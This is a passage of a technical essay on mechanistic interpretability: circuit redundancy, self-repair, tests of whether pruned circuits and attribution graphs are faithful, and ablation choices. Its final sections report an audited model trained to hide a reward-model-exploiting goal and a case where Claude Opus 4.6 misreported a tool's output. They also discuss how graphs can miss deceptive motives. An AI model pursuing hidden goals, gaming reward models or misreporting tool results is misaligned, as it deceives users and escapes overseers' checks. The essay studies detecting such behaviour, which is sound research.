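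Patching in both directions solves the problem for two inputs but not in general. If an output needs any two of three inputs, removing one while the other two are present changes nothing, and neither does restoring one after all three have been removed. Testing one input at a time in both directions would therefore give all three a score of zero.

What a circuit must include also depends on its purpose. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs the reverse. This makes sense if completeness means that removing the circuit stops the behaviour, because an AND gate fails when it loses any input, but an OR gate fails only when it loses all of them.

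An attribution graph includes both of two redundant sources, which single ablations may miss, but its edges don't show whether a feature needs one source or both. Suppose two sources each contribute 2 to a feature's pre-activation of 4. With a threshold of 1, the feature stays on at half strength after losing either source. Raising the threshold to 3 means that losing either source turns it off. The edges are the same in both cases, and each source gets half the credit.

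Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic includes a clear example of AND. For "36+59=", one feature responds to numbers ending in 6 added to numbers ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for either final digit, the whole pathway for the answer's last digit weakened, while the pathway for its approximate size was mostly unaffected. Suppressing the features for 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, and suppressing those for 9 made it answer 91.

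The transcoder needs such intermediate features because a feature's pre-activation is a plain sum. If one feature responded directly to the digits of 1+4 and 2+3, it would also have to respond to 1+3 or 2+4, because those two sums together use the same four inputs. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that an intermediate step must detect particular combinations of digits before another feature can represent their total.

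### Backup heads and self-repair

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contains redundancy that isn't visible on a normal run. Its three Name Mover Heads copy the right name into the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other heads that had contributed little, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began to copy the name instead. Similarly, ablating any one MLP layer except the first left performance good, but ablating all the layers after the first together made the model unable to do the task.

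The circuit also contains two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the loss on wrong predictions by making the model less confident. Ranking heads by absolute effect would put them alongside the heads they oppose.

These negative heads contribute to the backup effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablation of the three Name Mover Heads, and finds that the two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery. When the Name Movers no longer promote the correct name, the negative heads attend to it less and so suppress it less. The Backup Name Mover Heads work differently, by attending to the name more.

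For example, suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's lead. When a researcher ablates it, a negative head's contribution changes from −1.2 to −0.5, and a backup head's rises from 0 to +1.2. The lead falls by only 0.1, so activation patching gives the ablated head a score of 0.1, although the head added 2 on the original run.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. Ablating a layer affected only a few later ones. This compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

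Self-repair also occurs outside such specific tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that ablating single heads causes it in several model families and sizes, on text from the full training distribution. The recovery was incomplete on average and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head made the answer stronger. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would then get the sign of the head's direct effect wrong.

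Rushing and Nanda found that part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Suppose the head contributes 2 to the lead before normalisation, everything else contributes 8, and the divisor is 5. The final lead is 10/5 = 2, and the head's share is 0.4. If removing the head shortens the residual stream so that the divisor falls to 4.5, the lead becomes 8/4.5 = 1.78. The lead drops by 0.22 instead of 0.4, so rescaling repairs about 44% of the loss without any component changing its output. Small sets of neurons also contribute to self-repair, through a mechanism that Rushing and Nanda call Anti-Erasure.

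### False negatives in activation patching

Researchers usually judge attribution patching by how well it predicts the results of activation patching. Activation patching also has false negatives, which occur when other components compensate for the one a researcher replaces. It correctly measures the effect of changing that component alone, but a result near zero doesn't show that the component did nothing on the original run.

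Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark wouldn't count such cases as errors. They suggest that GradDrop may partly correct the problem, because blocking a later layer's gradient removes that layer's compensation from the estimate. They also question how much the problem matters for finding components with large direct effects, because direct logit attribution already measures those effects with little compute. Direct logit attribution can find the Name Mover Heads, which write to the output directly, but not redundant heads earlier in the circuit, which act only through other components.

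Patching random groups reveals some of the hidden redundancy. In the OR example, suppose each test removes A and B independently with probability 0.1. The output never disappears when A stays, but it disappears in 10% of the tests that remove A, because those tests also remove B. The average effect of removing A is therefore −0.1 instead of zero. Kramár and colleagues treat such interactions as a source of bias because they want the effect of patching one component alone, but here the bias is the only sign that A matters. This signal is weak, and would be weaker with three or more alternatives.

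Self-repair also complicates the evidence that influence scores predict real effects. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive components could dampen the effects of their ablations. They found that influence correlates with the effects of one feature on another, which is some evidence that the dampening isn't overwhelming. But they normally hold attention fixed in their interventions, and the heads in *Copy Suppression* compensate by changing where they attend. Freezing attention prevents that kind of repair, so an experiment could confirm a large effect that almost disappears when attention can change.

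### Single and joint effects in "Prune, Interpret, Evaluate"

Transcoder features seem to have the same problem as heads. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen and colleagues found an average of 4,188 active features per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B, counting a feature once for each position where it is active. Only about 6% of these in Llama and 4% in Gemma had any effect when patched alone. They attribute the many zeros to redundancy and compensation. That is plausible, but compensation would usually leave a small effect, so limited numerical precision might account for some of the zeros.

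They then compared three ways of choosing which features to keep: by exact single effects, by gradient estimates, and by gradient estimates adjusted for joint effects. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's output on indirect-object identification, where lower is better.

| Model and ranking | 50 features | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, exact single effects | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
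| Llama, gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama, gradient with joint effects | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, exact single effects | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, gradient | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, gradient with joint effects | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Ranking features by their exact effects did better than ranking them by the plain gradient with 50 features, slightly worse with 100, and far worse by 400. Only about 200 features have measurable effects, so the rest are tied at zero and their order is close to random, whereas the gradient still ranks them.

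Gradients don't solve the problem of redundancy, because in a smooth version of the OR case, the gradient for each input is also zero when both are fully present. A more likely explanation is that many features make small contributions that single tests don't detect, and the gradient ranks these reasonably well.

The adjustment for joint effects uses a synergy score. If $M$ is how much of the original behaviour a set of features restores, the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ is

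$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

For the AND case this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and for the OR case 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Positive synergy therefore suggests the features depend on each other, and negative synergy suggests they overlap. In Llama, the feature for words beginning with J had a synergy of about +0.16 with the one for given names, and about −0.38 with a feature for the name "Jacob".

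Chen and colleagues adjusted the ranking by testing each feature near the cut-off with eight features already selected. They took the median synergy and raised the feature's rank if it was positive, but ignored negative values so as not to penalise redundant features. With this adjustment, 50 features matched the output about as well as 75 chosen by gradient alone. They report that the methods converge at about 400 features, but on this task the advantage was only 0.01 at 100 and had disappeared by 200.

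This procedure can find features that work well with many of those already selected, but it is poorly suited to finding features that need one particular partner. For such a feature, the median over eight partners will probably be close to zero even if the sample includes the right one. The procedure also never tests two features together if both fall below the cut-off, so it can't recover an AND pair whose members look weak separately.

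The adjusted ranking also dropped a feature that responds to the "and" joining two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". Both gradient-based rankings included it in a circuit of 100 features but not in one of 50. Chen and colleagues warn that a circuit this small can roughly reproduce the model's output while leaving out part of the grammatical structure the model uses.

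## Testing whether a pruned graph is faithful

A circuit that reproduces the model's output can still lack parts that the model uses, so matching the output is only one test of a pruned graph. People use the word "faithful" for the answers to three separate questions:

| Question | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the kept parts suffice? | Ablate everything outside the circuit at once | The output stays about the same |
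| Is each kept part needed? | Ablate the kept parts one at a time | The output changes each time |
| Did pruning leave out anything that matters? | Keep the circuit and ablate many different combinations of the rest | The output stays about the same every time |

Suppose the right answer leads by 2, and three parts of the model contribute +2, +5 and −5 to that lead. A circuit containing only the +2 part is sufficient, because ablating the other two together leaves the lead at 2. The +2 part is also necessary, because ablating it reduces the lead to zero. But the pruned circuit omits the +5 part, which is important because ablating it alone changes the lead to −3.

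Researchers often run a fourth test, in which they ablate the whole circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If performance collapses, at least part of the circuit is necessary. The collapse doesn't show that every part of the circuit is necessary, or that the rest of the model is unimportant.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues mostly test individual claims in a graph, such as "feature A activates feature B". They change A in the original model and check whether B and the output respond as the graph predicts. They consider a strict test of necessity too narrow, because a mechanism can be worth identifying even if parallel mechanisms could produce the same output without it.

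A cross-layer feature writes to the MLP outputs of many layers, so adding the change at every layer would count some of it twice, because the change at layer 2 already alters what the layer 3 MLP computes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which they use in their ablation experiments. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, from the normal run, hold them fixed over a range of layers, and then let the later layers respond to the change.

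The disadvantage is that fixing the outputs blocks indirect effects inside the range. If A is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, changing A may alter a feature in layer 3, but that feature can't fully affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5. A wider range includes more of what A writes but blocks more of its indirect effects, so no single range measures everything A does. For each group of features in the acronym tests, the researchers chose the range with the largest effect on the answer. This is reasonable for checking whether a mechanism exists, but it makes the effects look larger than a range chosen in advance would.

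Direct edges are almost certain to pass this test because the experiment repeats the graph's calculation. The graph computes the edge from A to B by multiplying what A writes by what B reads. The experiment changes what A writes and measures the change in B's input. Both hold attention fixed at the same values, so if the edge is 0.8, switching A off will lower B's input by about 0.8. The match is guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where B reads its input.

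Only the indirect effects are informative, because they depend on whether the real MLP layers respond as the transcoder predicts. An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range and so includes their knock-on effects. But it relies on the transcoder for this, and errors can build up with each recomputation.

### Agreement over one layer and over many

When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model, the effects diverged over several layers, more in size than in direction. They made each change at one token position, either by adding a vector to the residual stream or by altering an earlier feature. They measured agreement in direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two effects have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

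One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared size of the real shift, the lowest possible error at a cosine of $c$ is

$$1 - c^2$$

which is 0.36 at a cosine of 0.8. So at this depth, the replacement model also got the size of the shift roughly right. In more detailed results for the largest transcoder, the cosine one layer on was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, the error is at least 0.64, so the replacement model's prediction would miss most of the real shift.

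Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, so the cross-layer design isn't the main cause of the divergence over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence seems at odds with the success of their case studies. One reason the case studies succeeded may be that they mainly involved checking whether an effect goes in the expected direction, which can be right even when its size is badly wrong.

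The replacement model can also reach the right output in fewer steps than the original. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders has a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit. The cross-layer transcoder matched the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step ones.

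### How a small circuit can pass by accident

In the example with contributions of +2, +5 and −5, the circuit sufficed only because the two ablated parts cancelled. Pruning methods that search for a small circuit with good performance are likely to find circuits like this, even if such circuits are rare.

Suppose there are ten parts outside the circuit, five contributing +1 and five contributing −1. Ablating any one of them changes the total, but ablating 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations leaves it unchanged because they include equal numbers of both kinds. A model with thousands of parts has far more combinations.

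A search can also remove more of the parts that oppose the answer than of those that support it, and the circuit then outperforms the model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a case of this on indirect-object identification in GPT-2. A circuit from an earlier method, DiscoGP, got 93% of the answers right with an average logit difference of 8.75. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model on their own prompts. The DiscoGP circuit's output distribution was also far from the model's, with a KL divergence of 6.7. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished this circuit from one found by another method, which was about as accurate but had a logit difference of 3.6 and a KL divergence of 0.17.

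Haider and colleagues argue that setting parts to zero or to their average pushes the model into unfamiliar states, where pruning may build a new solution instead of finding the existing one. They therefore replace the parts' activations with those from a contrasting prompt. This keeps the activations realistic, but two parts with opposite effects can still cancel out when both are replaced.

### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

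Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made circuits small in a different way. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights is nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote.

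For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to delete, balancing performance against circuit size. It set the deleted nodes to their average activation. At the same level of performance, circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the circuits were sufficient and necessary.

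Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on most comparisons in small two-layer models trained on simple stories, but found four reasons to distrust the pruned circuits:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the "right" continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was "when", and for a male name it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
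- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In a simplified indirect-object task, Drori pruned using only sentences about one male and one female character. The original model was also right 81% of the time when the two had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits got these prompts almost entirely wrong, apparently because they chose the gender opposite to the second name's instead of matching the first.

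Normalisation may explain part of this. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. A few nodes that each contribute weakly to the right answer can then together give it a high probability. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, the circuits needed for the same performance became much larger. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so holding the divisors fixed doesn't fully solve the problem.

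One objection in reply to the post was that a large enough search will find a working circuit for almost anything, and that this doesn't make the circuits for real tasks meaningless. This is a fair response to the nonsense-task finding, especially since the real task needed a much smaller circuit. It doesn't address the other three findings, which compare circuits for sensible tasks with the model they came from.

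Drori's experiments also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas the original experiments by Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day checking each of three circuits by hand. One circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text, so they predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause the model to fail. The unpruned model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on the pruning task, because it tests how the whole model behaves on new inputs.

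The hand-checked circuits therefore seem fairly secure. The 16-fold reduction seems less secure, because it depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks, and nobody checked most of those circuits by hand. Drori similarly argues that the results are evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against training sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports Drori's view of sparse training. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models were individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. But a model with interpretable weights can still yield a misleading circuit if the pruning is poor.

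Drori expects this problem to affect attribution graphs less because influence pruning doesn't directly optimise the output. Ranking by influence does avoid selecting for cancellations, but it includes no test for them, so the discarded nodes may still have large opposing effects.

### Pruning against an adversary

If ablating everything else at once is too easy a test, one can choose the ablations adversarially instead. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire used this approach to find the 150 subcomponents for "The princess lost" in their 67-million-parameter model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. About 10,000 of these are ever used, and about 205 matter at a typical token.

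To prune for one prediction, the method gives each subcomponent $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The adversary can then set the subcomponent's strength $m_c$ anywhere in the range

$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while an adversary can remove, weaken or leave alone any subcomponent with an importance of 0. The adversary uses gradients to look for the combination of these changes that most harms the prediction. The pruning procedure lowers as many importances as it can without losing the prediction.

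In the example with contributions of +2, +5 and −5, the adversary would remove the +5 and leave the −5, so the pruned graph has to keep the +5. It could still omit the −5, because removing it only helps the right answer. This affects how to read the graphs, because Bushnaq and colleagues built them to preserve the probability of one token, not the model's whole output. When only the 150 subcomponents in the graph for "The princess lost" are active, the probability of "her" rises to 1.000. So the graph is much better at retaining support for "her" than at explaining why the model was unsure.

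The adversary made a large difference in all three main cases:

| Prompt and next token | Full model's probability | Subcomponents without an adversary | Subcomponents with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost", "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost", "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| "< u , v", ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

Random ablations were not enough to find the missing parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the graph for the princess prompt against random combinations of ablations, 14 subcomponents remained, and an adversary could still reduce the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

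Success on a similar prompt wasn't a reliable check either. The six subcomponents from the princess prompt also predict "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895, even though they omit most of what the model uses. The small graphs are still useful for forming hypotheses. For example, running the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt gives "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts this.

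However, the larger graphs have only survived a fairly weak adversary, which took four optimisation steps and still lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383. Bushnaq and colleagues tried stronger adversaries on the whole decomposition, and the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore still badly distort the output.

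They suggest requiring a graph to be robust to the ablations a researcher might perform, but admit they have no satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough. They don't think a graph should have to withstand every possible attack, because inactive parts of a network interfere with one another slightly, and a strong enough adversary can add up this noise until it changes the network's answer.

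One good reason to require some robustness is that explanations of single prompts should fit together. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every prompt, each built to produce the right output for that prompt alone. For each prompt, ablating the other components would leave the output correct, even though the components amount to a lookup table and don't explain the model. An adversary exposes this by leaving some of the other components active, which changes the output. If the components are real, a set that explains one prompt should still work when the components needed for another prompt are active too.

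### An attribution graph is not the computation

Even a graph that passes an adversarial test is an incomplete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph is different from explaining the computation, because the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output. An edge shows how strongly one node influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them.

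For example, suppose a node has an activation $x = 2$, and its target responds according to one of two functions:

$$2x \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2$$

At $x = 2$, both functions equal 4 and have a slope of 2, so activation times gradient gives an edge of 4 for each. If a researcher switches the node off, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 2. At $x = 4$, they give 8 and 10. The edge therefore doesn't determine what an intervention would do.

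Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this objection applies to their own graphs, because those graphs use gradients that pass through nonlinear steps. It applies less strongly to transcoder graphs, where the inputs to each feature are linear, so one could recalculate which features are active from an unpruned graph and the features' thresholds. But the calculation would be valid only for the local replacement model on that prompt, with attention fixed, and it would omit any feature that an intervention might switch on.

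### How the choice of ablation changes the score

All these tests require replacing an activation with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the hand-made indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had measured its faithfulness as the share of the model's logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and reported 87%. Several reasonable changes to the test gave quite different scores:

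- Ablating individual edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With edges at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, and not just those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered it.
- Computing the averages over more prompts raised it.

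The edge-based test at specific positions best matches the proposed circuit, so its high score is concerning. A score over 100% means the circuit favours the right name more than the model does, which suggests that the circuit leaves out something that counteracts this preference.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's leads are both 2. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores.

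Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This can easily happen when the model is nearly undecided. If the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. Percentages are therefore least informative for close decisions, where reporting both leads and whether the answer changed would be more useful. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting worst cases too.

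Researchers have also asked what the right circuit would be if the whole algorithm were known, using Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from a program instead of trained. One of these models calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only token positions. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the edge looks unnecessary. But setting the value to zero destroys the position information and breaks the model, which makes the edge look essential.

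Both results are correct answers to different questions. An earlier evaluation had penalized three circuit-finding methods for omitting such edges. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods, and made all three work with edges, each recovered it perfectly. So whether a pruned graph is missing something depends partly on which information one treats as part of the task. Ablating with zeros is better for a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while averages over similar prompts are better for studying only which name it outputs.

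### Hypothesis tests and benchmarks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for some of these questions. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. The paper applies them to six published circuits. Synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, matched the ideal properties, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

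The results for synthetic circuits show that the tests can recognise a good circuit. The results for trained models are more mixed, which could mean that the circuits are incomplete or that trained models don't divide as neatly into circuits. Passing a statistical test supports a claim about a type of prompt and a chosen ablation, but doesn't guarantee that the circuit explains any particular output.

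Researchers usually compare methods using the benchmark in *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard and a private test set. They submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This avoids rewarding a method for one lucky threshold, but it mainly tests whether the kept components are sufficient. It doesn't adversarially test different combinations of the removed components.

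*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits. One combined several methods, and the other filtered out components with unstable contributions. Filtering probably removes a lot of noise. But a component that decides the answer on only a few prompts also has an unstable contribution, so a method could improve its average score by discarding components that matter in unusual cases.

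### Checking every subset

Testing every combination of a circuit's parts would give the strongest guarantee, but this is feasible only for very small circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 edges has $2^{400}$. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) therefore retrains the model so that it can perform a task with fewer edges.

Each round removes the edges with the lowest estimated effects, replacing their values with ones from a contrasting prompt. It then trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to match the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. The procedure keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task and general language ability stay within 5% of their original levels. On four tasks and eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 4 billion parameters, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than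 those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models. Senthil Kumar chose EAP-IG because it generally does best on MIB's circuit-finding track.

Nineteen of the resulting circuits were small enough to test exhaustively. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset of their edges met the accuracy requirement. The other eight contained edges that could be removed. Testing pairs of edges also revealed dependencies that single-edge tests missed.

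This is a much firmer result than a ranking can provide, but it applies only to the retrained model, the tested prompts and one kind of ablation. Some evidence suggests that the circuits still describe the original model. In 10 of 11 settings, they predicted its errors better than ordinary circuits of the same size did. On indirect-object identification, 17 of the 24 heads in the condensed circuit had roles documented in earlier research, compared with 25 of 61 in an ordinary circuit of matched accuracy. But training may have moved some of the computation to different edges, and matching outputs can't rule this out.

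An exactly minimal circuit is also likely to omit some of what the original model uses, such as one of two redundant heads. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed indirect-object circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. Proving that every kept edge is needed doesn't show that the missing edges are unimportant, and if the model has backup heads, some of the missing edges almost certainly matter.

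## What can be concluded when a node is missing from the graph

An attribution graph can leave out causes of a model's output, even though it looks like a complete list. Suppose a model tells a user something false, and a researcher builds an attribution graph for the statement to find out whether the model did so deliberately. If the graph has no node about deception, the researcher can't conclude from this alone that deception played no part.

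Arguments like this are likely to become more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort from fully decomposing models to detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

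### What the argument assumes

The conclusion follows only if four premises are true, and the shortcuts used to build a graph can make each of them false:

| Premise | What can make it false | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The graph traces every route of influence | Frozen attention omits effects that redirect attention | Changes in attention make little difference to the answer |
| Every relevant feature can appear | The transcoder may lack the feature, and inactive features get no node | Errors are small, the transcoder has a feature for the concept, and the answer doesn't depend on a feature staying silent |
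| Nothing below the threshold matters | A small input can decide a close choice | The discarded inputs are too weak, even together, to change the answer |
| The result doesn't depend on the threshold | Researchers set the threshold to keep graphs readable | The concept is missing from the unpruned graph too |

If the concept is missing even from the unpruned graph, the pruning threshold doesn't affect the conclusion, and only the first two premises are in doubt. If the concept appears at a pruning threshold of 95% but not at 80%, the conclusion depends on whether the discarded nodes matter.

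The argument also assumes that the feature labels are right. Ameisen and colleagues warn that researchers' interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. A feature that contributes to deception could therefore be in the graph under a different label.

Since these premises are rarely certain, it makes more sense to ask how strong the evidence is. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the graph, that the concept mattered, and let $q$ be the chance that the graph would show a node for it if it did. If such a node never appears when the concept played no part, then after finding no node the probability is

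$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If a node has a 10% probability of being a cause before we see the graph, its absence lowers that probability to about 2% when $q$ is 0.8, but only to about 7% when $q$ is 0.3. Here $q$ is the probability that a real cause appears in the graph, and we can estimate it only from cases where the cause is already known.

### A refusal with no visible source

In the disguised malware request, the user asked for an Office macro that would find passwords. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace them back to the request because of the error nodes at the scrambled words.

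The model refused the request, so a reader of this graph would not conclude that the request's content had no effect on the output. If the model had complied, the nodes over the scrambled words might have looked much the same, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that the model never detected that the request was harmful.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find the failure surprising, since the prompt is so unlike typical text that the transcoder probably reconstructs it badly. This is a serious limitation for audits, which often involve unusual prompts. The error nodes do at least show that something is missing. The share of influence that comes from errors is a better guide to how much is missing than the number of error nodes, because some of Anthropic's published graphs merge the error nodes from all layers into one per token.

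### A hidden goal that graphs did show

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to have a hidden goal, so that teams who didn't know the goal could practise finding it. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. It had learned about these biases from fictional documents, and further training penalised it for mentioning them.

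Anthropic's interpretability researchers later traced attribution graphs for this model, already knowing its goal. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features and found one that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed the biases or the fictional study describing them. This feature was active on all 100 short questions or statements that they put into a chat format, but on only one of them without the format.

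The graphs for three biased responses all included features related to the biases. The researchers then suppressed these features:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem the model has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1, after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |
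| Naming the best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The soup example is the most relevant to pruning. Most of the support for "Chocolate" came from features that are active in recipes of any kind, and the path from the bias features was weak. Yet setting the bias features to negative values changed the answer. This intervention is stronger than removing them, so the result doesn't prove that the path was decisive. But a strict pruning threshold could have deleted the only sign of the hidden goal, leaving a graph that attributed the answer entirely to the recipe context.

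These results show that a graph can reveal a motive, but they are weak evidence of how often graphs do so. The transcoder was trained on data that included the fictional documents, so it had a good chance of learning a feature for the goal. The researchers leave open whether their methods could find subtler goals that no document describes. They also marked nodes of interest in the original graphs so that pruning would keep them, so the default settings might have removed some of them. Even if the three prompts were a random sample, three successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with graphs missing the motive up to 63% of the time.

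### A false report of a tool's output

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses an attribution graph to argue that a motive was absent. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis had found features related to deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

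The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's output and promoted an answer ending in 92. The other attended to an answer ending in 91, which the model had calculated while reading the question, before it called the tool. The second mechanism determined the answer, and Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this earlier calculation, not from intentional deception.

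The graph is good evidence for where 491 came from. It is weaker evidence about intent, because a deliberately misleading answer would also have needed a source for the number. To assess intent, we need to know why the earlier calculation determined the answer. With two mechanisms competing, a fairly small contribution might have decided the outcome, possibly by shifting attention from one source to the other. The graph used methods from later work by Kamath and colleagues, which may have captured some effects of that kind.

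The timing is more persuasive. Features for deception and mistakes were active on the tokens after "491", and this activity can't have affected "491" itself because in a transformer later tokens can't affect earlier ones. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, also described the reply as deceptive at that point. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?"

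This suggests that the model detected the discrepancy after giving the answer, but it doesn't rule out a deceptive motive beforehand. A more direct test would be to suppress the deception features before the answer and see whether the model still outputs 491, but the system card reports no such test. The innocent explanation is still more likely, because the graph identifies a specific mechanism that is enough to produce the error.

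Anthropic researchers were more cautious about a similar absence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model wrote that it had used a calculator when working out the cosine of 23,423, although it had no access to one. Its graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers suggested that it was guessing. But they added that it might be doing something the graph didn't show, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

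### When software reads the graph

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that software can reduce the initial analysis of a graph from about two hours to 10–20 minutes. The process has four steps:

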